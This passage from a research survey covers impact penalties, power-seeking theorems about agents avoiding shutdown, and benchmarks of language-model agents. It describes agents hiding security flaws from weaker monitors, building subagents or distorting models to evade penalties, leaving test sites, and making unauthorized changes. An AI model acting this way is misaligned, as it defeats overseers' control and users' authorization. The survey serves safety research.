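This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, but it can be loose for many steps. With λ̄ = 1, λ_0 = 0 and η = 0.1, it allows 11 percentage points above the target after 100 steps, and only falls to one point after 1,100 steps.

The proof assumes almost nothing about impact. The bound would hold even if the overseers assigned their scores at random, as long as no other candidate got exactly the same scores as the fallback. Better overseers make the system more useful, because it can then reject harmful actions without also rejecting good ones.

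The main experiment tested both properties on 300 real software problems. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a quick, a moderate and a thorough patch, with the quick patch as the fallback. Half the time, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch, which it also scored highest. Ten overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

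| Setting | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved | Solved by a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quick patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target or below it, as the theorem predicts. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows the expected result of choosing between the quick and thorough patches at random, with the thorough one chosen just often enough to deploy the same share of flaws. The overseers did better than this by one to four problems out of 300. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the calibration works, but weak evidence that these overseers could tell a flawed patch from a sound one.

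The results were better in text-based games with labels for unethical actions. In one game, a 15% target reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a 10% target reduced the rate from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. At nearly equal violation rates, the agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, and the fixed-weight agent earned 62. In a sample winter run, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row because its penalty weight was too high for the less dangerous season.

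The guarantee limits how often violations happen, not how bad they are. A single catastrophe in a thousand steps is well within a 5% target, and Overman and Bayati say that the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. The method also needs someone to notice each violation, though a bounded delay only slows convergence. Because every safe step lowers the weight, a long safe stretch makes the system less careful. The algorithm as written lets the weight fall below zero, which would reward the agent for alarming its overseers, but the version for the software experiment stops at zero.

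### Meeting the letter of the penalty

Adjusting the weight of a penalty can't help if the penalty measures the wrong things. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases a kilogram of poison and another releases three kilograms of oxygen for the same output, the system chooses the poison at every positive weight. AUP lets the designer choose auxiliary rewards that reflect which waste matters, but the designer then has to choose them correctly, and the main reason for penalizing impact was to avoid that work.

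Commenters on Krakovna's post debated how much of this knowledge a penalty needs. Stuart Armstrong argued that it has to include some account of meaning, since a pedestrian's death matters and a pigeon taking flight doesn't. Krakovna replied that measures based on options already distinguish the two, because a death eliminates far more options. Turner agreed that such measures can do a lot, but thought they would miss distant harm, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, because it doesn't affect what the agent itself can attain.

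Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a more serious problem with measuring what the agent itself can do. In its example, an agent gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The short route passes a red button, and the agent is penalized if it becomes more able to press the red one. To avoid the penalty, the agent builds a second robot and sends it down the short route. The agent is as far from the red button as before, so the penalty stays at zero. A stepwise baseline makes the penalty even easier to evade, because the agent incurs none if it does nothing while its robot works.

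The loophole works only if the agent gives up some control over the robot it builds. If the agent could order the second robot to press the red button, the robot's position would count toward the agent's own abilities. This condition is hardly reassuring, since neither the penalty nor the agent fully controls the resulting robot. *Subagents and impact measures*, a summary of the results, concludes that an agent can use such machines to become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. Armstrong worked out these cases on paper, and a large set of auxiliary rewards would make the loophole harder to use. But a more capable agent would have more ways to use it, and Naiff and Goel add that such an agent could persuade a person to act on its behalf.

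They also describe a penalty without this loophole. It compares billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of a stock exchange, with what they would otherwise have been, whoever caused the change. But someone has to decide which facts count. If impact were measured by displaced mass, a slight shift in the planets' orbits over a billion years would outweigh the death of everyone on Earth. The agent also computes the penalty with its own model of the world, so it could lower the penalty by distorting the model.

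The repairs to the baseline and the weight don't close Armstrong's loophole, because the loophole depends on whose abilities the formula measures. Turner regarded side effects as a lesser problem than power-seeking, and thought it was hopeless to try to prevent them in a superhuman agent unless something first stopped the agent from seeking power. By mid-2020, Turner had spent a year on the mathematics of why agents would seek power. The AUP work later became part of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

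## Using impact measures to describe agents

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing how much reward it could earn under a range of goals. That attainable reward, averaged over the goals, can also describe how much power an agent has, even when it isn't part of the agent's objective. Turner's (2022) thesis first covers the penalty, then proves theorems about agents without it, and shows that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation.

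### From a penalty to a theory

Turner had connected the two in *Reframing Impact*, a series of forum posts written under the username TurnTrout (2019). Turner starts by asking why some events seem like a big deal to people, and answers that an event matters to someone when it changes what they can attain, so the state of the world is the wrong thing to measure. Turner then applies this idea to agents that affect one another, asks whether most agents would do best by seeking power, and ends with penalties as a way to remove that incentive. In an interview with Turner about both lines of work, the host of the podcast AXRP (2021) described them together as analyzing agents through the range of goals they can achieve.

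The formulas are also similar. AUP averages the absolute changes in a set of attainable values V_i. Averaging the V_i themselves gives a score for how well placed the agent is overall. An average of absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute change in the average, so an action with an AUP penalty of 0.2 changes this score by at most 0.2. But a penalized action can leave the score unchanged. For example, if there are only two attainable values and an action raises one by 3 and lowers the other by 3, the penalty is 3.

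An impact measure has several uses besides serving as a permanent penalty. One is to clarify concepts. For example, one well-known definition of existential risk includes events that drastically curtail humanity's potential, which is easier to make precise if impact means a change in what people can achieve. Other uses keep the penalty but narrow its role. It could restrain an agent that is still unsure what people value, and weaken as the agent gathers evidence. Developers could apply it only during training and testing, when nobody yet knows whether the model is safe. It could also stop a system with a limited job, such as answering questions, from reshaping the world to do that job.

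### POWER in a small case

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to clarify a disagreement. Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek power, while others thought this expectation came from treating machines like people. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, a discount factor γ and a probability distribution over reward functions R,

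POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where V*_R is the most discounted reward an agent could earn from s if its reward function were R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front converts a long sum into an average per step, so that POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave, or enter a hall with three doors, each leading to a room where it then stays permanently. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. After shutdown, the agent always receives the same reward, which averages 0.5. From the hall, it can choose the room with the highest reward, which averages 0.75. These averages are the POWER values of the two states at any discount factor. A hall with n rooms would have POWER n/(n + 1), so adding a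 tenth room increases POWER much less than adding a second room.

An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward chooses shutdown only if shutdown has the highest of the four rewards, which happens a quarter of the time. It enters the hall the other 75% of the time. This figure matches the hall's POWER because, with uniform rewards, the chance that a fourth draw falls below the best of three equals the average value of that best draw. In general, the action that leads to more POWER is not always the one that is optimal more often. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

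### What the theorems prove

The theorems don't depend on uniformly distributed rewards, because "most" in them means most of the ways to rearrange any reward function's values among the outcomes. For example, a reward function might give 10 for shutdown and 5, 2 and 0 for the three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so an agent maximizing average reward avoids shutdown in the other 18.

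The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best under some assignment, exchanging its reward with that of the first room makes the first room best. This pairs each assignment that favors shutdown with its own assignment that favors the hall, so at least as many assignments favor the hall as favor shutdown. The same argument applies at any fork where the long-run outcomes on one side include a relabeled copy of those on the other. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward tend to end up in the larger set of outcomes, and that they tend to avoid shutdown when it is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

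This sense of "most" counts every assignment equally, however unlikely a developer would be to choose it. It also ignores ties, comparing only the assignments that strictly favor one option with those that strictly favor the other. The theorems assume an optimal agent that can see the full state of an environment with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to generalize further but didn't prove it. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

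### Agents that aren't optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and shows that the counting argument needs only a parameter, such as a reward function, that can redirect the agent's choices. A decision rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if rearranging the parameter turns any preference for A into a preference for B. If n different rearrangements always do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then the rule prefers B for at least n times as many parameters as it prefers A. This settled a conjecture from the earlier paper that an option leading to 500 times as many outcomes should be preferred under at least 500 times as many reward functions.

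In one version of Pac-Man, the outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximizes utility survives in four of the six orders, and so does an agent that minimizes it. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two orders and has an even chance of dying in the other four. It also counts as tending to survive, because death is not more likely than survival in any order.

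The result also covers quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over outcomes. This doesn't conflict with Taylor's cost bound, which protects only if the base distribution puts little probability on avoiding shutdown. At the fork, a uniform base distribution already avoids shutdown 75% of the time, so staying close to it offers no protection.

Even a rule that ignores rewards and picks an outcome at random satisfies the theorem, since more outcomes require staying alive than dying. "Seeking power" here means moving to states from which more outcomes are possible, and doesn't imply any drive to reach those states.

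The argument is more tentative for agents that learn. Turner and Tadepalli consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player collects items from many rooms. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items couldn't make it go elsewhere. An algorithm able to explore three more rooms would stay in the first room if keys were worth more than swords, and leave if swords were worth more. They speculate from such cases that better training algorithms are more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will, under most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world. They add that the results wouldn't be worrying, or wouldn't apply, if an agent shared human interests, if nothing could retarget its decisions, or if retargeting changed its immediate actions but not the final outcomes.

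### Whether the theorems predict anything about trained systems

The abstract of Turner's thesis goes beyond optimal policies, suggesting that because most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance proposal, uses the results similarly, citing the theorem on optimal policies in a section on why capable systems develop self-preservation goals. Its sentence about the theorem is accurate, but a result about optimal policies doesn't explain what trained systems do. The same passage mentions a review that found no clear cases of fully intentional power-seeking in existing systems, probably because they weren't yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but a prediction of this kind should include how capable a system must be before a lack of power-seeking counts as evidence against it.

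Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that such arguments tend to merge: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which is the strongest. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. POWER is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that ability to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged part of this gap, writing that they didn't yet formally understand whether POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

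Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the hall has three rooms, an agent maximizing average reward enters Dreamland under 97% of reward assignments. If the theorem predicts behavior, developers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. But the number of states is a poor guide to behavior, in the original shutdown example as well, if a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same.

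This is a strong objection to treating the count as a forecast, because the count depends on how finely the modeler divides up the world. A defender could reply that states should count separately only when plausible goals distinguish between them, and that such goals distinguish many more outcomes outside Dreamland than inside it. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on an empirical claim about plausible reward functions rather than a theorem about all of them.

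Thorstad also objects that rearranging rewards reveals little about any particular agent. Thorstad imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. A crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways of rearranging these values among the four actions. This doesn't mean Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because people don't acquire their values by shuffling them, and a trained system need not do so either.

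The strength of this objection depends on how strongly training favors some goals over others. At the fork, a quarter of reward assignments favor shutdown. If training made each of those assignments 30 times as likely as each of the others, the agent would choose shutdown about 91% of the time, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues had noted that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

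Thorstad's evidence that training will select well is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do, as o3's broken promises showed in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

Some philosophers and researchers have tried to repair the argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which engages with Thorstad's work, agrees that the theorems rest on narrow assumptions, particularly that agents maximize a discounted sum of separate rewards. It uses a more abstract decision-theoretic framework to argue that power, in several senses, is a convergent instrumental goal to varying degrees. But it doesn't defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's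 extension of the theorems (2023) applies more closely to particular trained agents, since it considers how they behave in situations unlike their training.

Turner's own doubts are about inferring an agent's goals from its reward function. Reward changes a network during training, but as Turner and Tadepalli note, the resulting agent may not try to maximize reward. Turner later judged that the paper on optimal policies had made the mistake of assuming it would, and made it badly, while the paper on retargetability had done so to a lesser degree. Turner regretted having misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and came to agree with a critic who had called the focus on optimal policies misguided. The critic pointed out that humans perfectly designed for reproduction would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, which doesn't help predict how actual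 humans behave.

Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose actions because they care about the outcomes. But anyone using them to describe a trained system first needs evidence that the system is such an agent, and evidence of which outcomes training has led it to care about.

### Measuring influence in language-model agents

Researchers can measure how much influence a trained agent has, instead of deducing whether agents would seek power. One such measure from information theory, empowerment, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe. An agent with two buttons has one bit of empowerment if they open different rooms and none if they open the same room.

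Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a version called effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent actually does:

ℰ(π) = E_s[ I(a; s* | s) ]

Here a is the action that policy π takes in state s, s* is the state a random number of steps later, and I is the mutual information between a and s*. An agent that always pressed the same button would score zero, even if it could open many rooms. POWER, by contrast, depends on what the best policy for each goal could achieve.

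Their method, EELMA, estimates this from transcripts. Counting states doesn't work when the same situation can be worded in many ways, so EELMA first converts each observation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then learns to pick a transcript's actual later observation out of a set of random ones, both with and without knowing the agent's action. The more that knowing the action helps, the higher the estimate. The calculation never uses the agents' goals or rewards, although the researchers gave the agents many different goals to vary their behavior.

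In two text-based games where the true values could be calculated, the estimates tracked them well, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents that earned more reward across many goals also tended to have more empowerment. Without the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

Results in more realistic settings were mixed. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, Song and colleagues compared four models and found that empowerment correlated with reward in three of the four domains. The exception was shopping, possibly because those tasks also required reasoning about prices. On the Reddit tasks, a Qwen model performed poorly but had high empowerment, because 40% of its runs left the test site for the real internet. In a customer-service benchmark, smaller models had higher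 empowerment on retail tasks because they invented invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages. These cases count against empowerment as a measure of competence, though a safety monitor should give a high score to an agent that leaves its test site.

The researchers also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining access. They changed a shopping site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before starting their task. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative average means the estimates contain some error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. Still, EELMA identified the login as important without anyone labeling it.

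Song and colleagues warn that optimizing for empowerment can encourage agents to game the metric or explore unsafely, and they recommend combining the metric with measures of task success and explicit safety checks. Judging by the Qwen result, a developer who selected agents for high empowerment would favor ones that wander off the test site. The measure also misses influence that works by changing other people's beliefs or decisions.

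### Counting unauthorized side effects

Empowerment doesn't distinguish changes a user wants from changes they don't. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark that compares what an agent changed with what the user authorized. Each of its 201 tasks involves emails, calendar entries or support tickets, and comes with a list of permitted changes. Software replays the agent's changes and flags any that aren't on the list, apart from minor bookkeeping. For example, if a user asks an agent to reply to a customer about an outage, the agent shouldn't also comment on the linked internal ticket.

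The benchmark's creators ran 11 models once on every task, for 2,211 runs in total.

| Runs | Share with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|
| All | 15.2% |
| All that met the goal | 12.8% |
| Ambiguous tasks | 38.8% |
| Other tasks | 8.4% |
| Other tasks, goal met | 4.1% |

The 12.8% figure includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous, for instance because two emails fit the description, and the agent should ask which one the user means before changing anything. These tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them counts as successful. On the remaining tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. That rate still matters for an assistant that handles many requests a day, and a check of the final result alone could miss these changes.

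Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorized changes in 7.5%.

In SABENCH, someone decides which side effects matter by specifying the permitted changes for every task. Impact penalties were supposed to avoid this kind of work, but it makes violations easy to check. Three outside annotators reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and the majority agreed with the software on 72 of them. The score reflects whether changes were permitted, not how harmful they were, so an unnecessary internal comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer, but *Task Success Is Not Enough* separately reports how often changes were visible to outsiders.

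Like a penalty, the score could reward excessive caution if developers optimized for it, because an agent that always asked for clarification would never make an unauthorized change. The benchmark therefore also tracks unnecessary questions. In a test on 115 tasks, a policy of confirming before acting reduced three models' violations by 52% to 71% but lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

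### Making human power the objective

Designers can also use measures of power as quantities to increase. AUP discourages an agent from changing its own abilities, but a designer could instead reward it for expanding a person's. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that minimized a human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximized it were helpful. Song and colleagues cite more recent work, including a 2020 proposal by Du and colleagues for assistance via empowerment, a 2024 method by Myers and colleagues for assisting human users, and a 2025 paper by Ellis and colleagues on training language-model agents to empower humans.

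This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants. Suppose a person is standing in the hall with three doors, two of them locked. If the assistant unlocks both, the person's POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.75, whichever room they prefer.

The same objective can give the assistant a reason not to finish a job. If the person chooses a room and asks for help getting in, going inside leaves them with one outcome and lowers their POWER back to 0.5, so an assistant that maximized POWER would keep them in the hall. Having more options also isn't always better. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be more useful in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

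A designer also has to decide whose power counts, since helping one person gain control can take it away from others. An assistant might also raise its estimate of someone's empowerment without helping them. For example, a screen whose buttons each had a different but useless effect could score highly, like the invalid tool calls in the retail tasks.

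## Is the contrast in the formalism or in how it is used?

Researchers have used causal diagrams, quantilizers and impact measures both to describe AI systems and to design them, and each formalism lost something whenever its use changed. Those losses are evidence on a question MacDermott asked at the end of a post on models of agency, which was whether the division between the two kinds of work is misguided. One possible answer is that describing agents and specifying an ideal agent are different problems that need different mathematics. Another is that the mathematics is neutral and only people's purposes differ. A third is that the contrast is real but lies in the claims people make with a formalism, though some formalisms suit one kind of claim better than the other.

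### Different problems

MacDermott's chess example makes the clearest case that the problems themselves differ. Perfect play is easy to define. One scores every finished position as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. This definition uses only the rules of the game, whereas summarizing how an unknown program plays requires a record of its games.

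Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. Perfect play shows which moves keep a winning position, but not which mistake a beginner will make next. A program that predicted a beginner's moves perfectly, and played them, would lose to any strong player. Even a complete catalog of how every possible program plays wouldn't show which one is perfect without the rules, which determine what counts as winning.

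The paired subproblems on MacDermott's two lists also differ in emphasis. Whether an agent should care about what its choice would cause or what its choice would be evidence for is mostly a designer's concern.

Describing a system and designing one are different tasks, but they don't necessarily need different mathematics. Chess analysts, for example, grade human players by comparing each move with the one a strong engine would choose and adding up the value lost. Programmers built the engine to win, but analysts can use its evaluations to describe people who play very differently.

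Wentworth's distinction between existence proofs and characterizations looks more promising because it concerns the logical form of the theorems, but it doesn't match the division between design and description. The theory of causal influence diagrams contains both forms. MONA's designers rely on the result about missing paths, which covers every system that fits the graph. The converse is proved by constructing a single system, which matters most to an auditor, as a warning that a path alone doesn't prove an incentive.

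### The same equations for different purposes

Philosophers of science have long asked how a model comes to represent something. Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, answers with a formula: "S uses X to represent W for purposes P." S is a scientist or group of scientists, X is the model and W is some part of the world. A model can't represent anything by itself, because everything resembles everything else in countless respects. Someone has to choose which respects matter and how close a match to expect. Watson, for example, used a tin and cardboard model to represent the structure of DNA, but not the material it is made of.

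One of Giere's examples is a mass on a spring, with force F = −kx, where x is the displacement and k is the stiffness. The equation also fits a pendulum with a small swing or a molecule of two atoms, and it makes no claim about any of them until someone picks out a real object. It gives a period of

T = 2π·√(m/k)

so a mass of 1 kilogram on a spring with a stiffness of 39.5 newtons per meter should take one second to go up and down. Suppose it takes 1.1 seconds. A physicist who is describing the spring concludes that its stiffness is really about 32.6. A clockmaker who ordered a spring with a one-second period sends it back. Both used the same equation.

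Giere is mainly interested in representation but acknowledges in a footnote that scientists also use models for other purposes. In another footnote, Giere treats the plan for a trip to the supermarket, including the shopping list, as a model of the trip, though the plan may never apply to anything if an emergency intervenes. By the shopping-list test, that plan is a prescription. In a later paper, *An agent-based conception of models and scientific representation* (2010), Giere adds the user's intentions to the formula and concludes that models share no common nature, since almost anything can represent anything else. On this view, it would be a mistake to ask whether a quantilizer is really a descriptive tool.

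Toon (2012) objects that Giere's account doesn't capture what scientists are doing when they use a model to represent the world. *Models in Engineering and Design* (Poznic, 2021) gives a more definite account, which separates a representation relation from a design relation by their directions of fit and compares them in a lung chip, a weekend cottage and a jet engine. Both relations apply to the lung chip, which combines living human tissue with a microchip. Engineers remake the chip if one of its channels is wider than the plan allows, but they have to change the plan if the chip matches it and still responds to a drug in a way no lung would.

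An impact penalty is in the same position as the chip. Programmers compare their code with the formula and fix the code if the two disagree. They also want the number the code computes to reflect how much harm the agent is doing. At the chemical plant where a kilogram of poison was penalized less than three kilograms of oxygen, the code could have matched the formula perfectly and the formula would still have been wrong about the harm. A designer can therefore use one formula both to prescribe what the code should compute and to describe the world, in the same system at the same time.

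Purposes matter a great deal, but another of Giere's examples shows their limits. Physicists model water as a collection of molecules to study diffusion, and as a continuous fluid to study flow through pipes. The models don't conflict, because physicists use them to answer different questions. But the molecular model could in principle explain why the fluid model works, whereas no model based on fluid principles can represent Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles as molecules strike them. Adopting a new purpose can't fix that, because the fluid equations have no molecules in them. Similarly, a limit on KL divergence leaves the density ratio of a rare action almost unconstrained, whatever the developer intended the limit to do.

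### A norm that outlasted the description

Expected utility theory failed in one use and carried on in the other. It assigns each outcome a utility, multiplies by the outcome's probability, and ranks options by the total. In May 1952 Leonard Savage presented axioms for the theory at a symposium in Paris. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices between gambles. In the version that Savage later published, they amount to a lottery with 100 tickets:

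| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No set of utilities allows both. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

0.11·u($500,000) > 0.10·u($2,500,000) + 0.01·u($0)

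and preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires exactly the opposite. Within each pair, the gambles differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2.

Savage kept the axiom and switched his choice from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, writing that this had "corrected an error". *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts that later theorists mostly responded similarly. Kahneman and Tversky rejected expected utility as a description of how people choose, but thought that people would normally correct such choices once they noticed the inconsistency. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed preaching the classical theory to "bring reality closer to the theory".

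This looks like strong support for the view that only the use differs, since the axioms stayed the same while their purpose changed. But evidence could still bear on the norm. Guala (2001) argues in *The logic of normative falsification* that a dispute over what makes a decision rational and how to justify a norm was crucial in persuading economists that Allais's choices were a genuine refutation. If careful people keep making those choices after hearing the argument against them, that is a reason to doubt the axiom as a norm too.

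Experimenters have tested whether people accept Savage's axiom on reflection. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky showed 29 people an argument against whatever they had chosen, and violating the axiom remained the most common pattern. A repeat with 147 people, who were choosing for real money, gave a similar result. About 41% violated the axiom both before and after reading the arguments, and afterwards 50 of the 61 violations were of the kind Allais defended. In 2022, Nielsen and Rehbeck instead asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Of their subjects, 83% wanted to follow the axiom, and three-quarters of those then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% of the rule-breakers changed their choices, 16% gave up the axiom, and half did neither. This result is more favorable to Savage than the earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational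 Choice* surveys theories that compete with expected utility as norms, so expected utility hasn't fully survived as a norm either.

The axiom also doesn't determine which choice to correct. Savage could have restored consistency by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He changed the other choice instead because he considered tickets 1 to 11 on their own and decided that a sure $500,000 was better. Dietrich and colleagues argue that this reasoning works partly because it doesn't start from a premise about what rationality requires. An engineer whose agent violates the conclusion of a theorem has a similar problem, because at least one assumption must have failed but the theorem doesn't identify which.

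The theory leaves out the special appeal of certainty, which makes it a poor description of people who feel that appeal. But someone who thinks the appeal is a distraction would see the omission as an advantage when the theory is used as a norm.

### A description that traders helped to make accurate

A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price by a set date. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value, which Robert C. Merton had also reached by a different route. The inputs are the share's current price, the set price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price fluctuates). Traders can look up all of these except volatility.

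One can test the formula by running it backwards to find the volatility implied by each option's market price. Options on the same share with the same expiry date should all imply the same volatility. If a share trades at $100, its volatility is 20% and interest rates are zero, a one-year option to buy it at $100 is worth $7.97, and one to buy it at $110 is worth $4.29. If the second option trades at $5.00, its price implies a volatility of about 22%. A trader who trusts the formula sells that option, which looks expensive, and buys the other to limit the risk. Enough trades like this push the two implied volatilities together.

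MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, argues that traders' use of the Black-Scholes formula helped make it accurate. Black and Scholes had tested the formula on a New York broker's records and found only an approximate fit. Prices on the exchange that opened in Chicago in 1973 fitted even less well at first. Black then sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders used to spot expensive and cheap options. By the late 1970s, the discrepancies between the formula and market prices were too small to matter economically.

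The formula's assumptions also became more realistic. They include trading at no cost, unlimited borrowing at the riskless interest rate, and no penalty for selling borrowed shares, all of which were far from true in 1973. One of the changes involved the formula itself. Options dealers gained permission to buy shares entirely with borrowed money if their holdings stayed close to the hedge calculated from the formula. Black and Scholes called their assumptions "ideal conditions". MacKenzie points out that "ideal" can mean simplified, as in a frictionless surface, or desirable. Black and Scholes meant simplified, but economists who favored freer markets were promoting much the same conditions because they thought them desirable.

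The close fit ended with the US stock market crash of October 19, 1987. Under the formula's assumption about share prices, that day's fall in one index future had a probability of about 10^−160. Option prices have departed systematically from the formula since the crash. MacKenzie takes this as evidence against the suggestion that traders had simply been slow to learn the correct way to price options.

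Researchers dispute how much of the earlier fit was due to the formula. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) attributes the fit to both traders' use of the formula and wider changes in the market, and allows that such effects have limits. Brisset argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, and cites the 1987 crash as evidence. Mixon (2009) compared modern option prices with prices from the 1870s, when no trader had the formula, and found the same seven regularities in the implied volatilities. Traders could still have narrowed the gaps for a decade, but this finding makes a large, lasting effect less likely.

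### When engineers implement the formula

Engineers who train a model on a KL-penalized objective also act on a formula, and the trained policy may then fit that formula. This only partly resembles the options market.

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, distinguishes between causing something and constituting it. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances constitutes a promise rather than causing one. Publishing an option formula, by contrast, affects prices only through a long causal chain in which people learn it, trust it and trade on it.

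Both relations occur in training. If the code computes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, then that is the objective, whatever policy training produces. The link between the objective and the tilted distribution is mathematical, so it holds even if nobody trains a model. Whether the trained policy comes close to that distribution is a causal question, and someone has to measure it. Best-of-n involves less uncertainty, because drawing n samples and keeping the best caps the density ratio at n whether or not any training succeeds.

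MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, notes that a model built into software can have effects even when its users doubt it or have never heard of it. Training code is an extreme case, since a KL penalty changes a neural network whether or not the network has any beliefs about KL divergence. But MacKenzie also argues that not just any option formula could have become true through use. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled the value of every option, traders relying on the formula would have lost money and eventually dropped it.

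Gradient descent doesn't expose a bad formula in this way. If an engineer at the video site typed β = 6 instead of 3, the share of outrage clips at the optimum would be 0.17 instead of 0.26, and nothing in training would correct the mistake. A close match between a trained policy and its formula is therefore evidence only that the training worked, whereas a lasting match in the options market was at least weak evidence for the formula itself.

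Using a model can also make it less accurate. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes cases where using a mathematical model creates phenomena at odds with it. Proxy rewards are vulnerable to this, because training against a reward model makes the outputs it overrates more common. Impact measures are vulnerable too, as the agent that put the vase back on the belt showed.

### What each view predicts

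The three views make different predictions about what happens when people take a formalism from one use to the other.

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The problems differ | The new use needs its own definitions and theorems |
| Only the purpose differs | The definitions and theorems serve the new use equally well |
| Claims differ, and formalisms suit them unevenly | The definitions carry over, but conclusions fail where they depend on something the formalism leaves out |

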